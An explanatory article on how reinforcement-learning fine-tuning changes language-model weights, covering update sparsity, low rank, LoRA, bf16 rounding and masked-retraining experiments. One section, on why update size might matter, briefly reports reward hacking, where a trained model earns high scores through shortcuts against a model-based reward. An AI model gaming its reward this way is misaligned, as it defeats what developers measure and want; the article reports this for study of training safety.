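# Sparse and low-rank weight updates in reinforcement-learning fine-tuning of language models

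## What does reinforcement learning change in a language model, and how is the change measured?

Reinforcement-learning fine-tuning (RL fine-tuning) is a late stage of training a language model. It follows pretraining, in which the model learns to predict text from a huge collection of documents. In RL fine-tuning, developers have the model write answers, score each answer with a number called the reward, and adjust the model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The gains can be large. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero this way in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, and its accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for strong high-school students, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent.

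Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) found in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* that RL had updated only 5 to 30 per cent of the weights in the models they compared. *LoRA Without Regret*, from Thinking Machines, reports that training a rank-one adapter, a tiny set of added weights, worked as well for learning mathematics as training the whole model. The meaning of these results depends on which weights count as unchanged and on what rank measures.

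### Weights and weight matrices

A language model takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or piece of a word. It computes these probabilities using billions of stored numbers called weights, or parameters. Most weights are arranged in rectangular tables called matrices. The model represents each token as a list of several thousand numbers, and multiplying that list by a matrix produces another list. GPT-3, the example used in *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (Li, Zhang and Giannakis, 2026), is a stack of blocks, each with six matrices: four for attention, which combines information from different tokens, and two for a feed-forward network, which processes each token separately.

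A language model's weights are mostly small numbers. In *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, Miahi and Belilovsky (2026) found that the median weight magnitude was between 0.010 and 0.018 in five open models with 0.5 billion to 7 billion weights. Full fine-tuning allows every weight to change.

### Learning from examples and learning from scores

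Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is the simpler way to adjust a pretrained model. Developers supply example texts, and the model learns to reproduce them token by token. Training minimises the loss, which is the sum over all tokens of −log P(token | the tokens before it). The loss is small when the model gives high probability to each next token in the examples. The gradient is the set of slopes of the loss with respect to each weight, and a program called the optimizer uses it to move each weight a small distance to lower the loss.

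RL fine-tuning trains a model on episodes, each made up of one sampled output and its reward, rather than on example text to copy. Most of the evidence on small updates comes from RL with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which an automatic checker supplies the reward. Guo and colleagues, for example, required the model to put its final answer in a fixed place, such as a box, so that a simple rule could compare it with the correct answer.

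Suppose the problem is 17 × 24, and the model writes four answers. The first and last end in 408, which is correct, so the checker scores the four answers 1, 0, 0 and 1. Subtracting the group's mean score of 0.5 from each score gives each answer's advantage, which measures how much better or worse it did than the group average.

| Final answer | Reward | Reward minus group mean | Divided by standard deviation |
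|---|---|---|---|
| 408 | 1 | +0.5 | +1 |
| 398 | 0 | −0.5 | −1 |
| 418 | 0 | −0.5 | −1 |
| 408 | 1 | +0.5 | +1 |

The optimizer then adjusts the weights so that the two correct answers become more probable and the two wrong ones less so. This rule is the policy gradient ("policy" is the RL word for the model that produces the outputs). Gao and Gao (2026), in *bf16 Rounding Silently Discards Most RL Policy Updates*, give it in a form equivalent to

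∇J = E[A(y) · ∇log π(y)]

where J is the expected reward, π(y) is the probability that the model gives to answer y, A(y) is the advantage, and E is an average over answers that the model itself samples. The term ∇log π(y) is the direction in which to move the weights to make y more likely. A positive advantage pushes the weights along that direction and a negative one pushes them back. In the simple case every token of an answer shares the same advantage, so a correct solution with a muddled middle has its muddle reinforced along with the rest.

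GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), the method behind DeepSeek-R1-Zero, is distinctive in comparing answers within a group. Standard GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward from each answer's reward, then divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. That standard deviation is 0.5 here, and the division gives the last column of the table. The formula in *Klear-Reasoner* (2025) computes the standard deviation over all four answers; dividing by three instead of four in that computation would give about 0.87 in place of 1. Thinking Machines only subtracted the mean.

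*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, points out that dividing by the group's standard deviation gives extra weight to problems that the model nearly always or almost never solves. A correct answer's advantage is about +3.9 when one answer in sixteen is right, compared with +1 when half are right. If all the answers get the same score, every advantage is zero and the problem contributes nothing. In some of Gao and Gao's failed runs, every group became uniformly wrong and the gradient fell to zero.

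GRPO usually includes two brakes. One is clipping, which removes the incentive to push an answer's probability much further than a set ratio from where it stood when the model sampled it. The other is a penalty on KL divergence, which measures how far the output probabilities of one model, π, differ from those of another, π_ref, by averaging the log of their ratio over outputs y that π produces for a prompt x:

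D_KL(π ‖ π_ref) = E[log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x))]

KL divergence compares the probabilities that two models assign to outputs, and it is zero when those probabilities are the same. It does not directly measure how far any weight has moved.

Guo and colleagues trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero for 10,400 steps, with 32 questions per step and 16 answers per question. They set the KL penalty's coefficient to only 0.001 and replaced the reference model with the latest version every 400 steps, so the penalty made the model change more slowly but did not keep it close to its starting point. Miahi and Belilovsky used no KL penalty. The learning rate, which sets the scale of each adjustment to a weight, was 0.000003 in both projects.

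### How a computer stores the weights

Adjustments that small run into the limits of computer arithmetic. Most language models run in bf16, a format that spends 16 bits on each number: one for the sign, eight for the exponent and seven for the fraction. It resembles scientific notation with very few digits. Between any power of two and the next there are only 128 evenly spaced values, so the gap between neighbouring numbers grows with their size:

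- between 8 and 16 the gap is 0.0625
- between 1 and 2 it is about 0.0078
- around 0.01, where a typical weight lies, it is about 0.00006.

The gap between neighboring bf16 values near a weight w is 2 to the power ⌊log₂|w|⌋ − 7, where the half-brackets mean rounding down to a whole number. This gap is between 1/256 and 1/128 of the weight's magnitude. Ordinary rounding moves a number that falls between two bf16 values to the nearer one.

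For this reason, training usually keeps a second, more precise set of weights. The optimizer updates a 32-bit (fp32) master copy, where small changes can accumulate over many steps. The software then rounds the master copy to bf16, and the rounded copy generates answers. Gao and Gao found this arrangement in all six open-source RL frameworks they examined. Without a master copy, a change that disappears in rounding is lost permanently. *Full-Weight VLA Fine-Tuning Without an fp32 Master Copy Silently Erases Most Updates* (2026), which studies models that control robots, collects drastic cases from other projects. In one, a model trained entirely in bf16 scored 10 on a benchmark, compared with 90 for training in fp32 or mixed precision. The size of the loss may not carry over to language models, but the rounding works the same way in both.

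A researcher looking for changed weights has to choose between the model's master copy and its bf16 copy. A weight may have changed in the master copy and still round to the same bf16 value as before.

### The weight update and its sparsity

Write θ⁰ for all the weights before fine-tuning and θ¹ for all the weights after. The weight update is the difference θ¹ − θ⁰. Mukherjee and colleagues define update sparsity as

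sparsity = 1 − (number of non-zero entries in θ¹ − θ⁰) / n

where n is the number of weights. If 800 weights out of 1,000 end where they began, the update sparsity is 80 per cent. High sparsity therefore means that few weights changed. It does not mean that the model itself has become sparse: the 800 unchanged weights keep their old values and go on doing their work.

Applying the formula requires a test for "non-zero", and researchers have used several. Mukherjee and colleagues compared bf16 models from before and after training, and treated two values as equal if they differed by no more than 0.00001. This test detects any change to a weight near 0.01, because the neighbouring bf16 value is six times the tolerance away. Near 0.001, neighbouring values are only about 0.000008 apart, so a weight can move to the next value and still count as unchanged. The same is true of any weight below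 about 0.002, and at least 5 per cent of the weights are that small in each of the five models that Miahi and Belilovsky measured.

Miahi and Belilovsky used no tolerance and counted a weight as unchanged only if all 16 of its bits were identical. They mostly compared consecutive training steps rather than the start and end of training, so most of their percentages don't measure how many weights change over a whole run. If 1 per cent of the bf16 weights change at each step, after 400 steps nearly all of them may differ from their starting values, or hardly any, depending on whether the same weights change each time and whether they change back.

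*The Path Not Taken* (2025) uses a test designed for bf16 and reports lower sparsity on recent models than Mukherjee and colleagues found. It also examines different models, so the test may not fully explain the difference. A sparsity figure is nearly meaningless without the test used and the two checkpoints compared.

### Sparse and low-rank are different properties

Sparsity counts the entries of an update that changed. Rank describes how the entries relate to one another: it is the number of independent directions in a matrix, meaning the number of rows that one cannot build by scaling and adding the others. The two are easy to confuse because both sound like "a small change". A 4-by-4 example separates them. Here is an update that changes only the diagonal:

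```
0.1   0     0     0
0     0.1   0     0
0     0     0.1   0
0     0     0     0.1
```

It alters 4 of the 16 entries, so its sparsity is 75 per cent. But no row is a combination of the other three, which makes its rank 4, the highest that a 4-by-4 matrix can have. Now take the column (1, 2, 3, 4) and multiply it by the row (1, −1, 2, 1):

```
1    −1     2     1
2    −2     4     2
3    −3     6     3
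4    −4     8     4
```

All 16 entries are non-zero, so the sparsity is zero. But every row is a multiple of the first, so the rank is 1. Eight numbers, four for the column and four for the row, are enough to reconstruct the table.

For any input, the rank-one matrix can only add a multiple of (1, 2, 3, 4) to the output. The diagonal matrix can shift the output in any direction, although it changes only a quarter of the entries. Mukherjee and colleagues draw the same distinction for real models, noting that a low-rank update confines fine-tuning to a subspace, while a sparse update selects a few weights that may still span the entire space. An update can also be both sparse and low-rank, as when a single entry changes and the rank is 1, or it can be neither.

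### LoRA

Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, builds a limit on rank into the training itself. It freezes the pretrained matrix W and adds a product of two small matrices:

W′ = W + (α/r)BA

If W turns a list of d_in numbers into a list of d_out numbers, then B has d_out rows and r columns, and A has r rows and d_in columns. Only B and A change during training. Their product, BA, has the same shape as W but a rank of at most r, which the developer chooses in advance. The constant α scales the adapter's effect. Thinking Machines set α to 32 and found that dividing α by r makes the best learning rate nearly the same for every rank. Training normally starts with random numbers in A and zeros in B, so BA is zero and the adapted model is initially identical to the original.

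A low-rank adapter can have far fewer trainable parameters than the matrix it modifies. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, one of the open models in *Evaluating the effectiveness of open-weight LLMs for multi-domain Bengali text classification*, represents each token by 4,096 numbers, so a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix is a realistic example. Full fine-tuning adjusts all 16,777,216 weights in such a matrix. *Bayesian-LoRA* (2026) gives an adapter's trainable parameter count as r(d_in + d_out), where r is the rank and d_in and d_out are the matrix's dimensions. An adapter for this matrix therefore has 8,192 parameters at rank 1, or one for every 2,048 weights in the matrix, and 131,072 at rank 16. It would be as large as the matrix at rank 2,048. Li and colleagues cite an adapter with 37.7 million parameters for the whole of GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights.

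After training, one can add (α/r)BA to W and discard B and A, so the adapted model runs as fast as the original. The merged update may change every entry of W, as in the second 4-by-4 example. LoRA trained only 8,192 numbers, but a developer who counted changed weights could conclude that it had trained every entry of W.

### Why the size of an update might matter

RL fine-tuning is a form of outer optimization, a loop that adjusts an AI system as a whole, whether its weights, prompts, tools or arrangement of components, to raise an outcome score. Such a loop favours whatever raises the score, including behaviour that its designers did not want. Guo and colleagues found that more training steps against a reward from another model, instead of a fixed rule, could lead to reward hacking, where the trained model gets a high score through shortcuts. They therefore used that reward only in the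 last 400 of the 1,700 steps in their final RL stage. Another possible limit is a cap on the system's tuning capacity, the number of bits that its adjustable parts can store. In bf16, a rank-one adapter on the 4,096-by-4,096 matrix holds about 131,000 bits, against 268 million for the matrix itself. If most of the useful gains fit into the smaller space, the cap would sacrifice little performance. It would improve safety only if the unwanted behaviour needed more space than the gains do, which is uncertain because such behaviour may take very few bits to store.

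## How many weights does reinforcement learning change?

Developers of open models often publish the weights from before and after the RL stage, so anyone can compare them. Mukherjee and colleagues did this for ten pairs of models from the model-sharing site Hugging Face. With their tolerance of 0.00001, between 68.5 and 96.0 per cent of the weights counted as unchanged. For DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the figure was 86.0 per cent, even after thousands of training steps. In the SFT stages of three models, only 6 to 15 per cent of the weights were unchanged by the same measure.

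The paper defines RL broadly enough to include preference methods, which account for six of its ten pairs. The best known of these methods is DPO (direct preference optimization). DPO uses a fixed set of preferred and rejected answers, and raises the probability of each preferred answer relative to its rejected alternative. The model samples no answers during training, so there are no episodes in the usual RL sense. The two highest figures, 96.0 and 95.2 per cent of weights unchanged, both come from preference methods. The four models that learned from their own fresh answers left between 68.5 and 86.0 per cent of their weights unchanged.

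### A tolerance that hides small changes

That tolerance misses real changes to small weights. Neighbouring bf16 values near 0.0005 are about 0.000004 apart, so a weight there can move two steps and still count as unchanged. When both models are already in bf16, this error can only make the update look sparser than it is.

The appendix to the same paper shows how much the choice of tolerance matters. Mukherjee and colleagues repeated the count for twelve models with tolerances down to 0.00000001. The smallest tolerance is practically a test for exact equality, since only weights smaller than about 0.000002 can change by less than that without staying the same. The table lists eight of the twelve models and DeepSeek-R1-Zero, for which the appendix has no stricter count.

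| Model after training | Method | Learns from its own fresh answers? | Unchanged, tolerance 0.00001 (%) | Unchanged, tolerance 0.00000001 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eurus-7b-kto | KTO | no | 96.0 | 71.8 |
| Tulu-3-70B-DPO | DPO | no | 95.2 | 87.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | GRPO | yes | 86.0 | – |
| Tulu-3-8B-DPO | DPO | no | 81.4 | 76.0 |
| math-shepherd-mistral-7b-rl | PPO | yes | 80.8 | 52.5 |
| Eurus-2-7B-PRIME | PRIME | yes | 77.0 | 75.3 |
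| mistral-orpo-beta | ORPO | no | 76.9 | 73.2 |
| deepseek-math-7b-rl | GRPO | yes | 68.5 | 68.1 |
| mistral-orpo-alpha | ORPO | no | 53.2 | 50.4 |

Between the two columns, the share of changed weights rises from 4 per cent to 28 per cent in Eurus-7b-kto but barely changes in deepseek-math-7b-rl. A big difference between the columns means that many small weights moved by only a bf16 step or two. Such short moves seem to be common. *Training-Free On-Policy Distillation* (2026), which works with RL-trained versions of the 7-billion-weight model Olmo 3, puts the movement under small learning rates at about one bf16 step.

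Mistral-orpo-alpha, in the last row of the table, appears only in the appendix and falls outside the headline range. Even with the loose tolerance, only 53.2 per cent of its weights are unchanged, well below the stated minimum of 68.5. With the strict tolerance, the unchanged share across the twelve models runs from 50.4 to 87.6 per cent. These shares are still far from the SFT figures, but "5 to 30 per cent of the weights change" is too low for several of these models.

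A small percentage of a large model's weights can still be a large number. By the strict count, reinforcement learning changed 12.4 per cent of the weights in the 70-billion-weight Tulu model. That is about 8.7 billion weights, more than the 8-billion-weight Tulu model has in total.

### Counting again with a test made for bf16

*The Path Not Taken* replaces the fixed tolerance with one that grows with the weight. It counts a weight w and its later value ŵ as unchanged only if

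|ŵ − w| ≤ 0.001 × max(|w|, |ŵ|)

Any change to a bf16 weight is more than 0.0039 of the weight's size, which is above the 0.001 limit, so the test effectively checks whether the stored bits are the same.

| Starting model | Fine-tuned model | Training | Unchanged (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-1.5B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | SFT, mixed | 2.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | DeepScaleR-1.5B | RL, mathematics | 53.8 |
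| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Archer-Code-1.5B | RL, code | 52.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | DeepCoder-1.5B | RL, code | 45.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | ProRL | RL, mixed | 38.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | ProRL v2 | RL, mixed | 36.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Polaris-7B | RL, mathematics | 61.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | Polaris-4B | RL, mathematics | 79.3 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | Klear-Reasoner-8B-SFT | SFT, mathematics and code | 0.6 |
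| Klear-Reasoner-8B-SFT | Klear-Reasoner-8B | RL, mathematics and code | 69.5 |
| Qwen3-14B-Base | UniReason-14B-SFT | SFT, mathematics | 18.8 |
| Qwen3-14B-Base | UniReason-14B-RL | RL, mathematics | 68.3 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | UloRL-A3B | RL, mathematics | 91.7 |

RL left between 36 and 92 per cent of the weights unchanged, and SFT left between 0.6 and 18.8 per cent unchanged. The UniReason pair is the fairest comparison, since both versions start from the same model and train on mathematics. In that pair, 68.3 per cent of the weights were unchanged after RL and 18.8 per cent after SFT.

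Among the RL models in the table, the two versions of ProRL had the largest share of weights changed, at over 60 per cent. ProRL trained a 1.5-billion-weight model for more than 3,000 steps on mathematics, code, science, logic puzzles and instruction following. Three shorter projects in the table began from the same model and changed about half of its weights. Longer training may not fully explain the difference, because ProRL also used more varied data. But when researchers have followed a single run, the share of weights left unchanged has fallen as training went on. *Sparsity Curse* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports this in models with 1 billion and 4 billion weights. Mukherjee and colleagues saw it in a run of PRIME, an RL method that rewards the steps of a solution as well as its final answer, although there the unchanged share levelled off at around 80 per cent.

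Part of the drop comes from the test and not from the newer models. Wu and colleagues used the old tolerance of 0.00001 on two of the models in the table and found 77.4 per cent of weights unchanged for DeepScaleR, instead of 53.8, and 70.3 per cent for DeepCoder, instead of 45.5. The tolerance alone accounts for a difference of about 24 percentage points on these models.

Mukherjee and colleagues' survey also includes exceptions to the rule that RL changes few weights and SFT changes many. One SFT model, MiniMath, left 60.4 per cent of its weights unchanged, while a 7-billion-weight model trained with an RL method called GPG left only 46.5 per cent unchanged. The training method is therefore an imperfect predictor of how many weights change. Mukherjee and colleagues think the most important factor is whether the training texts resemble what the model already writes.

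The preprint *Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tunes a Sparse Subnetwork in Large Language Models* (Balashov, 2025) probably shouldn't count as a replication of the original survey by Mukherjee and colleagues. It describes experiments of its own, but its model families, range of 5 to 30 per cent, breakdown of a PRIME run and conjecture about retraining are the same as in the survey, which is the likely source of its numbers. It also wrongly expands GRPO as "Gated PPO" and ORPO as "Off-Policy RLHF". The independent support for sparse updates comes from *The Path Not Taken* and from Wu and colleagues.

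### Which parts of the model change

Mukherjee and colleagues examined two models layer by layer, one trained with DPO and one with PRIME, and found that nearly every matrix had a similar share of changed weights. The layer normalization weights, a small set that rescales the numbers passing between layers, were the exception and hardly changed. If RL had changed only a few layers, a developer could freeze all the others and know in advance which part of the model training would affect.

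Wu and colleagues also found that the size of RL updates stayed fairly steady across the intermediate layers, whatever their depth, but their results differ at the two ends of the model. They write that most RL updates occur in the "intermediate layers", in contrast to the token embedding, which turns each token into a list of numbers, and the output head, which turns the last list into token probabilities. Both changed little in their RL models, and layer normalization almost never changed. SFT models had the same pattern, except that SFT changed the output head a good deal.

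*AuroraRL* (2026) reports similar evidence for single training steps. It describes a system for RL across distant computers that saves bandwidth by sending only the weights whose bf16 values have changed. At each step, almost every matrix changed, but only in a small fraction of its entries.

The changes are less even inside a matrix. *The Path Not Taken* maps the changed weights in five models trained separately from the same 1.5-billion-weight starting point, and the changes line up in stripes. In three of the attention matrices, the stripes are rows with many more changes than others. In the matrix that produces attention's output, they are columns. The same rows and columns stood out early in a run and continued to stand out as the total number of changed weights grew. This pattern appears in every layer, which rules out simply freezing most layers.

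### Do the same weights change each time?

A count of changed weights at the end of training doesn't show whether each step changed new weights or the same ones again. Mukherjee and colleagues compared 21 checkpoints from one PRIME run and found that it mostly kept adjusting the same weights. On average, about 7 per cent of the weights changed between one checkpoint and the next. Twenty rounds of changes at that rate would be enough to change every weight in the model if they didn't overlap, but 72 per cent of the weights never changed. Another 8 per cent changed and then returned to their starting values, and 20 per cent ended up different.

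Separate runs also change many of the same weights. The researchers trained Tulu-3-8B-SFT twice with DPO, changing only the random seed, which affects details such as the order of the data. Each run changed 36.7 per cent of the weights. The second run changed 60.5 per cent of the weights that the first had changed, compared with the 36.7 per cent expected if the changes had fallen at random.

| What differed between the runs | Share of run 1's changed weights that run 2 also changed | By chance | Share of run 2's changed weights that run 1 also changed | By chance |
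|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed | 60.5% | 36.7% | 60.6% | 36.7% |
| Training data | 26.7% | 14.6% | 67.1% | 36.7% |
| Seed, data and method | 59.1% | 23.0% | 33.2% | 12.9% |

The seed experiment also shows how much training settings affect the number of weights that change. In the released DPO model built from the same starting point, 18.6 per cent of the weights counted as changed under the same test, about half as many as in the seed experiment.

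*The Path Not Taken* reports overlap among its five models as a Jaccard score, which is the number of weights that both runs changed divided by the number that either run changed. In the thirteenth block, the matrices score between 0.55 and 0.60, compared with 0.37 to 0.47 by chance. The runs used different training data and in some cases different RL methods, so a good part of the pattern must come from the starting model.

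Both baselines underestimate the overlap expected by chance, though, because they assume that every weight is equally likely to register a change. Miahi and Belilovsky point out that in bf16, larger weights need larger updates to register one. Two runs with random updates would therefore tend to change the same small weights, which may account for part of the observed overlap.

RL models that change the same weights can still change them in different ways. Wu and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between the updates of two RL models at each layer. This is 1 when two updates point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated, and it was close to 0 at nearly every layer. They were interested in model merging, which combines the weights of separately trained models to get one model with the skills of both, without further training. When they merged two RL models with 7 billion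 weights each, accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell below the average of the two originals. Merging two SFT models with the same methods improved accuracy. Wu and colleagues attribute the poor RL result to the updates' unrelated directions, which make them interfere with one another when added together.

### Retraining only the weights that changed

Mukherjee and colleagues then tested whether the unchanged weights played any part in the training. They trained a model normally and made a mask with a 1 for every weight that had changed and a 0 for every weight that had not. Then they retrained the starting model with the same data, settings and number of steps, but multiplied each gradient by the mask before the optimizer used it, so that the weights marked 0 stayed frozen. They compared the two trained models' weights and test scores. They ran this experiment once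 each with DPO and PRIME.

The partly frozen models did at least as well as the fully trained ones. Mukherjee and colleagues report that the masked DPO model averaged 41.9 per cent on five tests, compared with 40.3 per cent for the fully trained model. With PRIME, the masked model scored 72.2 per cent on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, and the fully trained model scored 69.8 per cent. That gap is about 12 problems, too few to show that freezing weights helps.

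The two models' weights agreed for 94.0 per cent of weights with DPO and 90.5 per cent with PRIME. These figures overstate how closely the second run reproduced the first, because they include the weights outside the mask, which the first run left alone and the second was not allowed to change. If the runs changed about the same share of weights as in the released versions of these models (18.6 per cent for DPO and 23.0 per cent for PRIME), roughly a third of the retrained weights in the DPO model and two-fifths in the PRIME model ended up with different values from the first run.

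The paper also reports 100 per cent agreement at a looser tolerance of 0.0001. But one bf16 step near a typical weight of 0.01 is only 0.00006, so a weight that training moved by one step would still match its starting value under this test. Many of the weights that training changed would therefore count as identical to those of the untrained model. The similar test scores are better evidence than the agreement between weights.

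A more practical problem is that the mask is known only after a full training run. A developer can't use it to save work or to fix a limit beforehand. Zhang, Mukherjee and Peng (2026), in *Understanding LLM Parameter Update Sparsity through the Lens of Fisher*, get around this by choosing the mask before training starts. For each weight θᵢ they estimate the diagonal Fisher information,

Fᵢ = E[(∂ log π(y|x) / ∂θᵢ)²]

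which measures how sensitive the probabilities of the model's own answers are to that weight. The estimate needs no rewards. It took 800 prompts with one answer each. They then ranked all the weights in Qwen3-1.7B-Base, froze all but the highest-ranked ones, and trained the model on mathematics with a variant of GRPO.

Training the top 5 per cent of the weights gave 98.8 per cent of the improvement on MATH-500 that full training gave. Training the top 0.1 per cent, about 1.7 million weights, still gave 85.2 per cent. In either case, training the same number of randomly chosen weights did much worse. Zhang and colleagues repeated each condition with four seeds, which makes the result more reliable than a single run, but they tested only one small model and one subject.

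*The Multiple Ticket Hypothesis* (2026) reports that training only a random 1 per cent of the weights matched full RLVR on several model sizes and kinds of reasoning problem. The successful masks barely overlapped, with a Jaccard score of 0.005 or less between any two, as chance predicts. However, the random-mask runs collapsed more often than ordinary ones, and the conflict with Zhang and colleagues' results for random masks remains unexplained.

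In the retraining experiment, the weights that RL normally changes were enough to learn the task. If the random-mask result holds up, many other sets of weights that barely overlap with them are also enough. Freezing the usual weights would then be a poor way to prevent a model from learning something, since training could probably use others.

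## Why do most weights appear unchanged?

Researchers have proposed three explanations for the unchanged weights. Mukherjee and colleagues attribute them to the training data, which in RL mostly resembles text the model already writes. Miahi and Belilovsky cite bf16 rounding, which hides small changes. *The Path Not Taken* cites the structure of the pretrained model, which it claims steers changes towards some weights and away from others. All three could be partly right. The best way to distinguish them is to check the 32-bit master copy, where nearly every weight should change if rounding is responsible, but few should if training really leaves most weights alone.

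### Training on the model's own answers

Mukherjee and colleagues reason that a model needs little adjustment when it trains on familiar text, such as its own, and that RL therefore changes fewer weights than SFT, which usually uses text from elsewhere. They looked at two exceptions to this pattern, SFT on a model's own answers and DPO on answers unlike its own.

The SFT case used rejection sampling, in which the model writes answers, a checker removes the wrong ones, and the model trains on the rest as ordinary example text. DPO data counts as familiar here if the model has already gone through SFT on the same data. All figures in this table use the paper's fixed tolerance of 0.00001.

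| Model | Training | Familiar text? | Unchanged (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | SFT on its own correct answers | yes | 91.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | the same, in repeated rounds (RAFT++) | yes | 69.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-DPO | DPO | yes | 81.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-SFT | SFT | no | 6.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-SFT | DPO | no | 6.8 |
| Zephyr-7b-Beta | DPO | no | 7.7 |

The training rule alone doesn't determine how many weights appear unchanged. SFT left 91.2 per cent of the weights unchanged in one model, while DPO left only about 7 per cent unchanged in two others.

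The KL penalty, which discourages a model from drifting away from its starting point, had little effect on how many weights stayed unchanged when Mukherjee and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with a variant of GRPO. They found 69.8 per cent of the weights unchanged with the penalty and 68.8 per cent without it. Gradient clipping, which caps the overall size of the gradient, also had little effect.

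However, the comparison between familiar and unfamiliar text does not isolate the effect of familiarity. The models and datasets differ from row to row, some of the models are public releases from other groups, and Mukherjee and colleagues did not test the effect of learning rate. Training on unfamiliar text at a higher learning rate would produce a dense update for both reasons. The two Qwen rows also differ by 22 percentage points, although both start from the same model and use its own answers. Something besides familiarity, perhaps the amount of training, must account for that difference.

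The reasoning also has a gap. Familiar text may well produce small gradients, but the usual optimizer doesn't turn small gradients into small steps.

### How rounding hides a step

Almost all language models train with some version of an optimizer called Adam. For each weight, Adam keeps a running average of recent gradients, m, and a running average of their squares, v. It then moves the weight by

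step = η · m / (√v + ε)

where η is the learning rate and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. If the gradient is the same at every step, m equals √v and the weight moves by almost exactly η. Making every gradient ten times smaller shrinks m and √v equally, so the step stays the same. What does shrink a step is a gradient that keeps changing sign, because positive and negative values cancel in m but not in v. With the usual settings, a gradient whose sign was as random as a coin toss would give typical steps of about a quarter of the learning rate.

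Miahi and Belilovsky also derive an upper limit on the step:

|step| ≤ η · √((1 − β₁) / (1 − β₂))

β₁ and β₂ set how slowly old gradients fade from the two averages. At the common settings of 0.9 and 0.999, the limit is ten times the learning rate. Updates in real training should stay far below that. Even an artificial sequence of 100,000 near-zero gradients followed by large ones produced updates of at most 6.57 times the learning rate.

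For example, a weight of about 0.02 might be trained with a learning rate of 0.000003. The weight lies between 1/64 and 1/32, where neighbouring bf16 values are 2 to the power −13, or about 0.000122, apart. The master copy starts at a bf16 value, so it must change by half that gap, about 0.000061, before it rounds to the next value.

| Steps upward | 32-bit master copy | bf16 copy |
|---|---|---|
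| 0 | 0.0200195 | 0.0200195 |
| 10 | 0.0200495 | 0.0200195 |
| 20 | 0.0200795 | 0.0200195 |
| 21 | 0.0200825 | 0.0201416 |

The weight changes at each of the first 20 steps, but the model's bf16 copy doesn't change until the 21st. This assumes that every step goes in the same direction. If the steps go up and down at random, the weight's typical distance from its starting value grows only with the square root of the number of steps, so it takes about 400 steps to move as far.

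Smaller weights change more easily because bf16 values are closer together at small magnitudes. At this learning rate, a single full-sized step is typically large enough to change only weights with magnitudes below about 0.00077. In the five models that Miahi and Belilovsky examined, between 2.4 and 5.2 per cent of weights are that small. Based on weight size alone, roughly 95 to 98 per cent of bf16 weights should therefore stay the same at each step.

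Over 400 steps of GRPO on mathematics problems, repeated with four random seeds, the share of weights that appeared unchanged averaged about 99 per cent in all five models and stayed above 98 per cent at every step, even though about 99 per cent of the gradients were non-zero. The share can exceed the prediction because many gradients change sign, and because a master weight that starts at a bf16 value is as far as it can be from the points where it would round to a different value.

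An appendix says these main results came from pure bf16 training, in which changes lost to rounding could never accumulate. But a separate run of a 1.5-billion-weight model, which kept a 32-bit master copy of the weights, gave nearly the same result, with more than 99.4 per cent of the bf16 weights unchanged at each step.

The visible changes also overlap heavily from step to step. Miahi and Belilovsky found that at most about 3 per cent of weights differed between steps 32 apart, whereas 32 per cent would differ if each step changed a completely new 1 per cent. A weight near a rounding boundary can flip back and forth between two values while its neighbours stay the same.

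### Changing the learning rate and the number format

If rounding hides the changes, larger steps should reveal more of them. Miahi and Belilovsky found that higher learning rates did leave fewer weights unchanged, but they could test only a limited range because training became unstable above about 0.000005. *The Path Not Taken* reports that most of the sparsity disappeared at a higher learning rate, but gives no figure. RL generally needs smaller learning rates than SFT to stay stable, so rounding could produce much of the difference in sparsity between them even though both use bf16.

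Miahi and Belilovsky raised the learning rate from zero to 0.000003 over the first 20 steps of each run. The share of unchanged weights fell from nearly 100 per cent to about 98 per cent as the rate reached its peak. It then recovered to between 99 and 99.5 per cent, although the learning rate stayed constant. They attribute the recovery to Adam, in which m reacts to rising gradients faster than v does, so the early steps overshoot.

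The most direct evidence comes from Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SparseRL-Sync*, who counted changes in the master copy and the bf16 copy during the same runs. They trained a 30-billion-weight Qwen3 model in five ways: with GRPO, with two of its relatives, with training and answer-writing running at the same time, and with the model acting as an agent. At each update, between 99.4 and 99.7 per cent of the master weights changed, compared with 0.6 to 0.7 per cent of the bf16 weights. They also rounded the weights from the GRPO run to other formats:

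| Format | Weights changed at each update (%) |
|---|---|
| fp32 (master copy) | 99.46 |
| fp16 | 2.43 |
| bf16 | 0.61 |
| fp8 | 0.07 |

Fp16 has 16 bits, like bf16, but uses ten of them for the fraction instead of seven, so its values are closer together and about four times as many changes show up. Fp8 has only eight bits, and almost no changes show up. The same training run looks almost completely dense or almost completely sparse depending on the format. In the other models Hu and colleagues tested, which had between 8 billion and 671 billion weights, at least 98 per cent of bf16 weights also stayed the same at each update.

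Those counts cover single updates. Sparsity at the end of a whole run is a harder test, since a master copy lets small changes add up. Miahi and Belilovsky cite *RL's Razor*, a 2025 study of forgetting by Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, as finding that training entirely in 32-bit numbers eliminates the sparsity. *The Path Not Taken* describes the same result slightly more cautiously, saying that most of the sparsity vanished and that performance on the task did not improve.

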